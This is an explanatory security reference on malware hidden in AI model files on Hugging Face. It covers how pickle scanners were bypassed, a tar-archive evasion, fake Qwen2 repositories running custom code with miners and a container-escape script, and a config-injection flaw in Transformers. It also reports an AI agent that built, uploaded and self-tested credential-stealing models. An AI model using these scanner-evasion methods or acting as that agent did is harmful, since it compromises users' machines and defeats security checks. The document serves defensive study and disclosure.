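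The researchers first looked for ways that a model file can make a program load a pickle. They examined the code of popular AI libraries and found 22 such loading paths in five of them: PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow/Keras and Nvidia's NeMo. A path might load a plain pickle file, a pickle inside a ZIP archive, or a compressed pickle inside a different type of archive. The researchers used the same obvious payload for every path, a call to a well-known function that runs operating system commands, so if a scanner missed it, the reason was almost certainly the packaging.

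All four scanners missed the payload in 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's scanner did best, covering three paths, but within those it still failed on a Keras file with one ZIP archive inside another. Hugging Face's picklescan missed NumPy and Keras files in ordinary ZIP archives.

Liu and colleagues also looked for errors that stop a scanner but not the program that loads the model. They found nine, including six in the ZIP module involved in the checksum flaw JFrog reported. Seven of the nine worked against all four scanners.

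The last test checked the scanners' blocklists. The researchers searched Python's standard library and three common packages for potentially harmful functions that scanners might not know about. An automated analysis narrowed 1,805 candidates to 447, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code to test which ones an attacker could use. This identified 104 usable functions, and the researchers found 29 more by hand, for a total of 133. About half could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three scanners missed all or nearly all.

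The researchers deliberately looked for dangerous functions that were not on the scanners' blocklists, so a very high miss rate was almost certain. The result shows that the blocklists had large gaps, but the figures are not detection rates for malware in general, because most malicious files found on the Hub have used better-known functions.

Covering three of the 22 loading paths is 14%, but the paths are not equally common. All four scanners could detect the payload in a plain pickle and in a standard PyTorch ZIP archive, the usual forms of a pickle copy of DeepSeek or Qwen. Many of the missed paths belong to Joblib and NeMo, which few people use to load a chat model. However, an attacker can choose an unusual format and persuade people to load it by providing instructions.

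The count of missed functions also somewhat understates the usefulness of Hugging Face's picklescan, which shows users a list of everything a pickle file imports, including functions it does not recognize. Liu and colleagues argue that the list is little help because many dangerous functions have harmless-sounding names.

### What has been fixed since

Protect AI accepted some of the reports and upgraded its online scanner to handle nested ZIP archives, Joblib's compression and some of the missed functions. It paid the researchers $6,000, but more than 40 of their reports were still waiting for review when they published.

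Picklescan's maintainers have fixed at least two of the nine errors. In one, picklescan looked for the names of imports in the wrong place, which GitLab lists as fixed in version 0.0.27. The other was the mismatch over PyTorch's identifying number, fixed in version 1.0.3 in February 2026. Snyk credits Peng Zhou, who worked on the study, with reporting it. Version 0.0.33 also blocked at least one of the NumPy functions. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting picklescan package* (2026) credits Tong Liu, the study's lead author, and another researcher with reporting that function.

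The developers of the AI libraries were less willing to make changes. Keras closed one loading path in version 3.9.0. Nvidia closed one in NeMo but put off closing another for a year, saying it could not fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable". The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, said the reported path was an intentional feature.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full test on current scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that six of eight defenses, including picklescan and Guardian, detected one of the earlier study's malicious files. This is a small sign of progress, but one file can't show how many of the 133 functions or 22 paths the scanners now cover.

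### Blocklists and allowlists

In its account of the three picklescan flaws, JFrog also defends blocklists. It argues that a strict allowlist slows developers down, makes them miss deadlines, and encourages them to turn the protection off. JFrog thinks a blocklist works better if a research team keeps it up to date. It sells a scanner backed by such a team, so it benefits from this conclusion.

Good evidence supports part of JFrog's argument. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that flair, a text-processing library, turns off PyTorch's restricted loader because its models need functions that the loader does not allow. Liu and colleagues report that NeMo does the same. People who load models through these libraries therefore get no protection from PyTorch's allowlist, and many probably don't know it.

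The application security company Checkmarx takes the opposite view in *Free Hugs*, which describes how its researchers got past picklescan with a debugging tool that comes with Python. Picklescan's maintainer added the tool to the blocklist, and ModelScan copied the fix. Checkmarx then found another way through asyncio, which the maintainer also added. JFrog's third flaw got around that asyncio entry, so adding a reported function to the blocklist had not safely covered it. Checkmarx also used a loading function from PyTorch to show that blocking every dangerous part of Python would not be enough.

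Checkmarx wrote that "Blocklists are NOT good security", but it did not think an allowlist would solve the problem either, because models need too many different functions and keep changing.

Trail of Bits built the allowlist for its tool Fickling from 3,000 pickle files in the Hub's most downloaded repositories. It allowed only imports of functions that could not run code, read or change parts of an object, find other Python objects, or load more serialized data. These conditions rule out getattr, so Fickling would probably reject the harmless training_args.bin files in some Qwen fine-tunes, which import it.

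In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files, which the company had made by adding payloads to safe ones. The 1% false alarm rate may be too low, because the safe files in the test may have overlapped with the 3,000 the company used to build the list. Trail of Bits does not say whether they did.

PickleBall, the tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each AI library. It analyzes the library's source code to determine which functions its models need, then enforces the list while a model loads. PickleBall replaces any import that is not on the list with a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if the model uses the placeholder. Some models can therefore load even if their files contain a few unlisted imports that they never use. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added less than a millisecond to the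 median loading time.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. One of those three tools, ModelTracer, loads a model and monitors it for suspicious requests to the operating system.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious models caught | Harmless models refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist of imports | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
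| ModelTracer | Blocklist of system requests | 44 of 84 (52%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist for all models | 84 of 84 (100%) | 95 of 252 (38%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 of 84 (100%) | 51 of 252 (20%) |

Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that were not on its blocklist, and three loaded a second file that contained the payload. The ninth hid its payload after the pickle's stop instruction, where it would not run without another malicious file. ModelTracer missed 40 models partly because it did not count reading or writing files as suspicious.

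The allowlists caught all 84 malicious models, but earlier scanners had already found 82 of them on the Hub, so the test is better evidence about known attacks than new ones. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm. Pradhan and colleagues later bypassed PyTorch's restricted loader with an attack that had a 63% evasion rate across the ten scanners they tested.

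Most users would experience lower refusal rates than the allowlists had in these tests. All 95 models that PyTorch's restricted loader refused came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. It loaded every model from the other 12 libraries. The two versions of YOLO also account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15% contained at least one file the restricted loader would refuse.

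An allowlist's refusals should rarely matter for copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. The only pickle file in a fine-tuned copy is often a file of leftover training settings, which Kellas and colleagues also found in versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Rejecting this file would not stop anyone from using the model, so JFrog's objection to allowlists is much weaker for these models than for YOLO.

An allowlist in a separate scanner does not prevent parser mismatches. If Fickling scanned a file before loading and couldn't open the archive inside, it would have no imports to check against its list. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader avoid this problem because the program that loads the file also checks each import as it loads. Users can run Fickling this way too. An allowlist applied at loading time protects an individual user better, but a blocklist is more practical for the Hub, which has to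 scan models from every library and can't control how people load them.

Despite their disagreement over lists, JFrog, Checkmarx and Trail of Bits all recommend safetensors over pickle.

### Why a failed scan should count as a failed check

With the extension and checksum flaws that JFrog found, picklescan returned an error when it scanned the malicious file. The attack worked only if a person or program then treated the file as though it had passed.

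According to PyPI, picklescan exits with code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails. A company's download script would let both of JFrog's files through if it blocked files only on code 1, but not if it accepted files only on code 0. JFrog advises organizations to remove a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason.

The same rule should stop all nine errors that Liu and colleagues found, if the scanner reports the error. It would also have helped with the ZIP flaw that Sonatype reported, which made picklescan crash. It would not help when a scan finishes normally but misses something, as when picklescan 1.0.3 reported no issues for seven modules it did not block. It also would not help when a scanner skips a file because of its extension, unless the user also refuses files that no scanner has read.

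PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* describes modelaudit-picklescan, which is a separate tool from picklescan despite the similar name. If the tool runs out of time, cannot interpret part of a file or has to stop early, it lowers its verdict and does not report the file as clean.

Applying the rule across the Hub would block some legitimate models, since about 7% of the real pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample had no valid scan result. Hugging Face would have to find out why before it could block such files without disrupting many users. Someone choosing among thousands of copies of Qwen can follow the rule easily, because there is nearly always another copy with a completed scan or with its weights in safetensors.

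## Fake DeepSeek-R2 and Qwen2 models with malicious pickle files

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found malicious pickle files in two repositories that posed as Chinese models, which the nullifAI repositories had not done. One used the name DeepSeek-R2, and the other had a configuration file that described a Qwen2 model.

### The fake DeepSeek-R2

JFrog found the first fake model in a repository called dtonala/DeepSeek-R2. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles, 2024) reports that its PyTorch file delivered XMRig, a cryptocurrency mining program that would use the victim's processor and electricity to earn money for the attacker. Peles describes the model as concealing a "crypto miner download", which suggests that the file fetched XMRig from elsewhere.

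JFrog's page is dated July 23, 2024, but this must be wrong because Peles mentions the popularity of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. The page's web address also refers to a funding crisis at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. According to JFrog's *A Vulnerable Future* (2025), that crisis began on April 16, 2025. A copy of the page existed by September 28, 2025, so JFrog must have published it between those two dates. If only the year is wrong, the true date is July 23, 2025.

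DeepSeek had not released R2, although Peles refers to its "beta status", so people eager to try it had no official repository to compare with the fake. Peles points to the file format as a clue, because DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors.

A repository's file list shows the file format before download, but the format alone is weak evidence of a fake. Many legitimate reuploads contain pickle files, and a fake can carry malware without them. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) listed repositories named DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6 that used a Python script to install a data-stealing program. The account name is a better guide, since DeepSeek would publish a new model from its own account.

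Peles does not say how the Hub's scanners labelled the fake R2, how many people downloaded it, or whether Hugging Face removed it. Researchers documented the fake Qwen2 model in much more detail.

### The disguised Qwen2 file

On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded a model called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model. Its name did not mention Qwen, but its config.json specified the Qwen2 architecture, with a hidden size of 896 and 24 layers. Transformers would therefore treat the repository as a Qwen2 model and try to load its weights from pytorch_model.bin. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory published on March 30, that file was 10,240 bytes long and contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell instead of real weights.

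The uploader made 12 commits in two days, including five within 11 minutes on March 28. The advisory suggests they were still adjusting the payload.

ModelShield, the research tool that runs models and monitors their behavior, flagged the file three days after the first upload. By then the repository had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the Hub showed either "No issue" or "Queued", so a visitor would have seen no warning. The advisory does not list each scanner's result. The last commit was on March 28 and scans normally take a few minutes, so the queued scans had probably been stuck for about two days.

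Hugging Face removed the repository within two days of the report. Amazon also took action against the attacker's server, which was hosted on its cloud, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, the paper on ModelShield.

Researchers and automated tools probably account for many of the 108 downloads, so the figure is not a count of victims. They probably also account for many downloads of joblib-scanner-bypass-poc, a repository listed in the same paper that is labeled in its name as a test of a way past scanners and had 192 downloads in 13 days. Neither the paper nor the advisory reports a victim of lqc_model.

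ModelShield found the file while scanning 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It identified 41 as malicious, and the researchers classed two of them, including lqc_model, as real-world malware. By the time ModelShield scanned them, the Hub's scanners had fully flagged only six of the 41 and partly flagged one. The Hub's scanners may do better on ordinary malware, because many of the 41 have names like "scanner-bypass" and were apparently built to avoid detection.

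Other uploaders used the same disguise. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a larger wave of fake Qwen2 models that October.

### An archive format that scanners no longer expected

PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives by default since version 1.6, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Very old versions used tar archives, and Liu and colleagues found that torch.load still accepts them so that people can open old models.

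The uploader of lqc_model used this old format. According to the advisory, scanners checked for a ZIP archive and either failed to read the tar file or skipped it, while PyTorch unpacked it and ran the pickle inside. This was a parser mismatch, like several of the picklescan faults. The tar file was more dangerous than the 7z archives in the nullifAI case because PyTorch could not open those.

The uploader left the payload's commands as readable text in the file, without encrypting or encoding them, so a scanner that had unpacked the archive would have found an obvious call to run operating system commands.

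Liu and colleagues had described this gap in August 2025, seven months before the upload. The ModelShield researchers call lqc_model the first documented use of it in a real attack. When they tested scanners on a tar file with a different payload, Picklescan 1.0.4, ModelScan and Fickling missed it, but ModelAudit caught it. ModelAudit also flagged all nine malicious PyTorch models from the Hub scan, including lqc_model. The advisory's claim that "every existing static scanner" expects a ZIP archive is therefore too broad.

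Scanner developers can fix the fault by making their tools unpack every archive type that PyTorch accepts. Neither the advisory nor the paper says whether Hugging Face has done this.

### How large the weights should have been

A scanner could have detected that something was wrong without opening the archive. The settings in config.json determine roughly how many parameters a model has, and the file was far too small to hold that many.

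The advisory gives only the hidden size (896) and the number of layers (24), but these are enough to calculate a minimum file size. Each layer of a standard Qwen2 model with this hidden size has two 896 × 896 attention matrices, used to combine information from different tokens. At two bytes per number, these matrices alone take up 24 × 2 × 896 × 896 × 2 = 77,070,336 bytes, or about 77 megabytes (MB). That is more than 7,500 times the size of the actual file.

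Qwen2-0.5B, the model in the earlier safetensors example, has the same hidden size and number of layers. Its other dimensions give a fuller estimate.

| Part of the model | Numbers stored | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Three matrices of 4,864 × 896 in each of 24 layers | 313.8 million | 628 MB |
| Attention matrices and smaller tensors | 44.1 million | 88 MB |
| Table of 151,936 tokens × 896 values | 136.1 million | 272 MB |
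| Total | 494.0 million | 988 MB |

The total matches the "0.5B" in the model's name, meaning half a billion numbers. A genuine file would be about 96,000 times larger than the fake. If the publisher had stored each number in four bytes, the genuine file would be nearly two gigabytes.

The advisory estimates that the weights should take up about 300 MB, which would make the file roughly 30,000 times too small. That estimate is less than a third of the correct figure for 16-bit weights. It would be about right for a model compressed to five bits per weight, but the advisory does not mention compression. The file is still far too small to hold the model. Even if all 10,240 bytes were weights, they would fill fewer than six of the 4,864 rows in a single matrix.

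Visitors can do a rough version of this check using the model's name and the file sizes shown on the Hub. At 16 bits per parameter, each billion parameters takes up two gigabytes, so a 7B model needs at least 14 gigabytes. The flagged fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B discussed earlier had 15.2 gigabytes of weights, which is about right for its 7.6 billion parameters. A compressed copy will be smaller, but not thousands of times smaller.

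A fixed minimum file size would be less useful. ModelShield treats files under one kilobyte as likely to contain only a payload, but lqc_model's file was ten times that size, so a scanner has to compare the file with the model it is labeled as.

Some malicious files would pass even this comparison. An attacker could add a payload to a complete set of real weights, or fill a fake file with random numbers until it was large enough. Small files can also be legitimate. A LoRA adapter, for example, stores only the changes that fine-tuning makes to the original model. The second piece of real-world malware in the ModelShield study imitated one of these adapters, so its small size would not have looked strange. It collected information about the victim's computer and sent it to outside servers. The Hub's scanners did flag that file.

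### Whether loading the model runs the payload

According to the advisory, a victim only had to load lqc_model through Transformers in the usual way. Transformers would pass the weights file to torch.load, which would run the pickle and open the reverse shell.

In the attack recorded in the ModelShield paper, PyTorch unpacked the archive while Transformers was loading the model. The pickle then started a command shell, which contacted the attacker's server. A summary table in the paper lists the attack under model execution, the stage after loading, but the detailed record is better evidence. It shows that the attack did not require the victim to prompt the model.

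But the test used a version of PyTorch older than 2.6, the release that made the restricted loader the default. The researchers had two environments for PyTorch models, one with PyTorch 2.4.0 and Transformers 4.44.0, and the other with PyTorch 1.13.1 and Transformers 4.30.0. They do not say which one ran the payload.

With weights_only=True, the loader stops with an error when it reaches an import instruction for anything not on its allowlist, before the file can call it. The allowlist doesn't include the built-in Python function that the payload in lqc_model needed to execute text as code.

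PyTorch had warned users about the new default since version 2.4. To explain the change, its developers cited a ByteDance intern who put malicious code into checkpoints to attack the training of large models. They also warned that the restricted loader would reject some harmless files, especially those that store a whole model object instead of only its tensors. Users can permit extra functions individually or turn the restriction off.

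PyTorch released version 2.6 in January 2025, 14 months before lqc_model appeared. Someone who loaded the file with a current version and the default setting should have seen an error, and the reverse shell should not have opened. The restricted loader in 2.6 is also supposed to reject old tar archives, which would stop the load before PyTorch read the pickle.

Transformers adds its own protection by setting weights_only=True when it loads pickle weights, including old archives, through torch.load. Since mid-2025 it has also refused to load pickle weights with any PyTorch version older than 2.6. A current installation should therefore reject lqc_model, although neither the advisory nor the paper reports testing one. The advisory's description of the attack is accurate for at least one older setup but too broad as a warning to all Transformers users.

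### Who remained exposed

The risk depended mainly on which loader the user's software chose.

| How the user loaded the file | Would the payload run? |
|---|---|
| PyTorch before 2.6, weights_only not set | Yes |
| PyTorch before 2.6, weights_only=True | Probably not |
| PyTorch 2.6 or later, default setting | It should not |
| Any version, weights_only=False | Yes |

The second row includes "probably" because the restricted loader had a flaw until PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0. Nothing in the advisory suggests that lqc_model exploited the flaw.

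Many research projects require a specific old version of PyTorch for reproducibility, and anyone who tried a new model in such an environment could have been exposed. An old version of Transformers made this more likely because it might not use the restricted loader. Users could also lose the protection by opening a file directly. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* described a safeguard that worked when people loaded a model through Transformers but not when they used the underlying library.

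Updating PyTorch did not protect people who loaded models through libraries that turn the restriction off, such as flair and NeMo. PyTorch 2.6.0 also applies the new default only if the calling program has not supplied its own pickle module. An administrator can restore the old default for a whole system with an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run. Another variable forces torch.load to use the restricted loader even if a program specifies the unrestricted one, which helps people who cannot edit the program that loads their models.

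The restricted loader's error message creates a further risk. According to the message, setting weights_only to False will probably make the file load, but users should do this only if they trust its source. Someone who believed that lqc_model was an ordinary Qwen2 model might have changed the setting despite this warning. A user who sees this error for a supposed copy of Qwen should look for a safetensors version, because ordinary Qwen weights contain only tensors and do not need the unrestricted loader.

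### Fake Alibaba packages with malware in a model file

A safe default also fails if the attacker writes the program that loads the model. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (May 22, 2025) reported two such programs on PyPI, the main public site for sharing Python packages. A user named ai-aliyun published them as ai-labs-snippets-sdk and aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk. Aliyun is the Chinese name of Alibaba's cloud service, so the packages looked like official tools for working with Alibaba's AI.

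After installation, the package loaded a PyTorch file called model.pt, which ran hidden code. The code gathered information about the victim's computer and sent it to a storage address on Alibaba's own cloud, where the traffic would look less suspicious. JFrog gives no download figures.

A Python package can run code by itself, so the attackers did not need a model file. They probably hid the code in one because many tools that check packages read the Python source but do not open model files. PyTorch 2.6 was already available when JFrog found the packages, but its default of weights_only=True could not guarantee protection because a package's author can set the option to False. The Hub's scanners could not catch the file because victims installed it from PyPI, not Hugging Face.

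## The qwen2-tiny campaign and malicious model code

In September 2026 someone began uploading fake Qwen2 models with the payload in custom model code, so they did not need a malicious pickle file. The code runs only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True. PyTorch's restricted loader, which should stop lqc_model on an up-to-date computer, does not check these code files.

Pluto Security uncovered the campaign. According to Antipov's October 31 summary of its findings, the company found 31 malicious repositories, uploaded in two waves under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small Qwen2 models for testing. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by October 28 but contained no model.

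### How the code ran

Transformers has to run a model's custom code before it can load the weights, because that code determines where the weights go. The attacker relied on this normal behavior, not a flaw in the library, to run the Python file named in config.json. The table compares this with loading a genuine small Qwen2 model.

| Step | Genuine Qwen2 model | qwen2-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers reads config.json | Finds an architecture it already supports | Finds the name of a Python file |
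| Transformers checks trust_remote_code | The setting makes no difference | The user must have set it to True |
| Transformers prepares the model | Uses its own Qwen2 code | Runs the attacker's file |
| Transformers loads the weights | Reads them from a safetensors file | There are none |

The attacker's script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. It also deleted miners that other attackers had left on the machine. Some versions opened a reverse shell.

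The request for custom code should have made users suspicious. Transformers has its own code for Qwen2, so users have no reason to enable custom code for a small, unmodified Qwen2 model. They did have a reason to enable it for DeepSeek-R1 when that model was released.

### Why AI servers were the target

Antipov says the attacker was counting on people who run models on their own graphics cards with Xinference or GPUStack. Both programs manage models on a server and make them available to other users or applications. Antipov does not say whether either program turns on trust_remote_code by itself or the operator must turn it on.

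These servers are attractive to a cryptocurrency miner because they have powerful graphics cards and often run day and night. The choice of a tiny test model also makes sense, because someone setting up a server may want to check that it works before downloading many gigabytes, and is unlikely to examine a model they plan to delete minutes later. An operator who turned on custom code for one model that needed it might also leave it on for the next.

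Other attackers have targeted similar machines. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes PoeLLM, cryptomining malware that mostly infected servers running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

### Why the scans did not reveal the threat

The Hub's automatic checks did not detect the threat in qwen2-tiny. Antipov does not give the exact labels, so it is unclear whether visitors saw "No issue" or no result for the Python file. According to Pluto, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not identify what the Python code did.

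A newly written script matches no known malware, and Python is not a dangerous format in the way that pickle is. A scanner has good reason to flag a pickle file that starts another program, because nobody expects a file of weights to do that. A Python file may start another program for ordinary reasons, such as compiling code for a graphics card. A scanner that flagged every Python file would also flag the official DeepSeek-R1 repository.

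JFrog had promoted its scanner as one that works out what code does, but its examples were of code stored inside model files. Palo Alto's rules, which cover Guardian's successor, should let a scanner find harmful commands in custom model code if it recognizes them. Neither company's scanner found the harmful commands in this case. Antipov quotes no reply from Protect AI, JFrog or Hugging Face, so the explanation comes only from Pluto.

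A scanner could have flagged qwen2-tiny without analyzing what the script did. The repository was presented as a model that Transformers already supports, yet it had custom code and no weights. Any one of these facts can be innocent, since some publishers upload only settings or a tokenizer, but together they justify a warning. An attacker could get past this check by adding real Qwen2 weights, which are free to download.

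### How much harm the campaign did

The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, nearly nine-tenths of them of qwen2-tiny. If the total was below 33,000, the other 30 averaged about 120 to 150 each, close to the 108 downloads of lqc_model. Only qwen2-tiny clearly attracted more attention than an obscure malicious upload normally would.

Pluto warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. Anyone who downloaded qwen2-tiny without permitting custom code should have been safe from the script. One server may also have downloaded the repository many times, particularly if an automated test fetched a fresh copy on each run.

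Uploaders can also inflate the download count to make a repository look popular. The Hacker News reported that a fake OpenAI model got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours in May 2026, and that these numbers were suspected to be artificial. Antipov reports no such suspicion about qwen2-tiny.

The attacker's income is better evidence that the miner ran on other people's machines. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in Pearl, a cryptocurrency. If every download of qwen2-tiny had produced a working miner, each miner would have earned only about 18 cents in total. Either most downloads never led to mining or most of the miners ran only briefly.

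The campaign had lasted at most two months by the time of Antipov's report, so $5,000 works out to at least $80 a day. Neither Pluto's estimate nor Antipov's article gives the earnings of one machine. About 80 machines running continuously would account for the money if each earned a dollar a day, or about 16 if each earned five dollars. The attacker could also have infected many more servers for shorter periods. The wallet may also have received money from attacks outside Hugging Face, and the attacker may have had other wallets.

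Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently in one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. A security team running the file in a test environment could have produced the same pattern, but nine machines starting together looks more like a real cluster that had loaded the model on every server. Their combined mining time was less than one hour, so nearly all of the $5,000 came from elsewhere.

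An attacker with access to a company's server through a reverse shell could copy passwords, private data or access keys worth far more than the mining income in the wallet. Antipov reports no evidence on whether this happened. Deleting the miner may leave the backdoor in place. He passes on advice that anyone who loaded one of the models with trust_remote_code turned on should check the server for signs of intrusion and replace every credential accessible from it.

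### The removals and the return

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, removed the linked accounts.

A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. If the total of 31 covers both waves, the first had 12. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of a container, an isolated environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the server. Many operators run models in containers partly to protect the main system from untrusted programs, and this script was meant to take over that system.

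Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by October 31, but a copy under another account was still available. Removing accounts did little to stop someone who could open new ones for free and upload the same files again. Hugging Face could block exact copies by their hashes, but changing one character in a script would give it a new hash.

### Who was behind it

Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, but has not identified a person or group. It cites simplified Chinese comments in the code, control servers on Alibaba Cloud, and the attacker's active hours.

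The evidence for the attacker's language is suggestive but not strong. An attacker can copy code that contains someone else's comments, and anyone can rent a server from Alibaba. Working hours can indicate a time zone, but many countries share one. The three clues are more convincing together, and the attacker's use of ModelScope fits them.

The evidence for a financial motive is much stronger, because the script installed a miner and removed competing ones. Nothing in Antipov's report connects the campaign to the developers of Qwen, whose model name the attacker used.

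### An AI agent that published malicious models

On November 24, 2026, JFrog again found malicious custom code, this time in the credential-stealing models mentioned at the start of this reference. JFrog has high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, built, uploaded and tested them. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

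The agent first published a fake Llama model with three separate ways to run its code. The table shows the defense against each.

| Where the code was | What blocks it | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom model code | Leaving trust_remote_code off | Anyone who turns it on |
| Two pickle files | The default loader in PyTorch 2.6 or later | Users of older versions, or anyone who turns the restriction off |
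| Chat template | The sandbox in Transformers | Servers that run templates without a sandbox |

The payload collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings, including those that let a program control other parts of a company's server system. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably not have stopped the upload, since a company's model servers need to reach Hugging Face anyway. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let those servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

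Fourteen seconds after publishing the fake Llama model, the agent ran the payload on its own machine and uploaded its own OpenAI key, a database password and its list of tasks. JFrog learned from this data that the agent was also operating a phishing server. The phishing server makes it less likely that the models were a harmless research test, although it doesn't rule out an authorized security exercise.

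The agent then created nine malformed repositories to test how programs load tokenizers. Its second malicious model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face, was a fake Mistral model. Unlike the fake Llama model, it contained nothing a pickle scanner could detect. It searched for the folders and databases used by what appeared to be one particular model-serving system, so the agent or its operator may have had a specific target.

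The fake Mistral model and qwen2-tiny exposed the same weakness in the Hub's scanning, a month apart. JFrog's researchers discovered the agent's models, but JFrog's scanner on the Hub apparently produced no visible warning for the fake Mistral model. A scanner checking one file cannot connect a suspicious account's uploads, as people investigating the account can.

The agent did much less damage than the qwen2-tiny campaign. JFrog found no data from a real victim, and Hugging Face disabled the agent's repositories within hours, whereas the qwen2-tiny campaign had gone on for weeks. But the agent produced two malicious models and nine test repositories in one day, and an attacker could easily run it again under new names. Its mistakes, such as uploading its own password, helped JFrog understand the operation, and a more careful agent might avoid them.

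### The configuration flaw in Transformers

Leaving trust_remote_code off would have blocked the custom model code in qwen2-tiny and in the agent's models. But for about six months, a flaw in Transformers let a model's configuration run code even with the option off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* explains the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which Hugging Face fixed in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026.

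The flaw came from how Transformers read settings and loaded code. The library copied every entry in config.json into its own settings, including internal ones that a model publisher had no reason to control. One internal setting determined which program the library used for attention calculations. Since March 2025, Transformers had been able to download faster versions of such programs, called kernels, from the Hub.

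A malicious configuration could set the internal value to the name of a repository containing the attacker's code. Transformers would treat that repository as a kernel, download it and import it as a Python package. Importing a package runs code in it, so the payload could start before the user received the model. The library never checked trust_remote_code when it loaded code this way.

Existing protections in Transformers removed the internal setting when saving a configuration and replaced the public version when reading one. But Transformers did not remove the internal setting when reading a configuration, the only point where an attacker could supply it.

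An affected copy of Qwen could have contained genuine safetensors weights and no Python files, and given normal answers. The malicious code would have been in the separate kernel repository, so even correct scan results for every weights file in the Qwen repository would not have covered it. A scanner could have caught the problem by checking config.json for the internal setting. Pluto does not name any DeepSeek or Qwen copy that used the flaw, or report any real attacks that did.

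### Which versions were exposed

Pluto traces the vulnerable route to version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025, and says it remained in every release until 5.3.0. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the change that introduced the route and explains why earlier versions lacked it.

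The user also needed an optional package called kernels. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during the 187 days, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeats that figure. But the kernels package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller figure is a much better guide to how many installations were exposed, though neither equals the number of computers, because automated systems install the same packages repeatedly.

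Pluto argues that the requirement concentrated the risk, because people with powerful graphics cards are the most likely to install kernels. Their servers are also more likely to hold valuable data and cloud passwords. This is a good reason to take the flaw seriously, but 232 million is still not a realistic measure of exposure.

Pluto gave the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 (critical), which Hugging Face lowered to 7.8 (high). The text of the public record still describes the flaw as "critical". GCVE also shows an EPSS score, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The score was about 0.5% on September 2, 2026.

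### The fix and the late warning

Since version 5.3.0, Transformers ignores the internal attention setting and one similar setting when it reads a configuration. It also requires trust_remote_code=True before loading a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel account.

Pluto criticizes the first change because it is a blocklist, and would prefer an allowlist of entries that a configuration may set. The second change covers more cases, since Transformers should still reject an unofficial kernel even if an attacker finds another way to supply its name.

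Pluto reported the flaw on February 23 through huntr, a site where researchers submit security flaws, but an automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Pluto then contacted Hugging Face directly, and Hugging Face released the fixed version about ten days after the original report.

Users had much less chance to learn about it. A short item about kernels in the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability, but not that it could run code or bypass trust_remote_code. The public CVE record did not appear until May 24, 81 days after the fix, and SiliconANGLE dates Pluto's disclosure to June 4. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of Transformers downloads, or seven to eight million a week.

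Hugging Face published the corrected code under the title "Fix kernels security issue" before it announced the fix. Such a delay can give users time to update before attackers learn the details, but an attacker who followed the project could have worked out the flaw while most users didn't know they needed to update.

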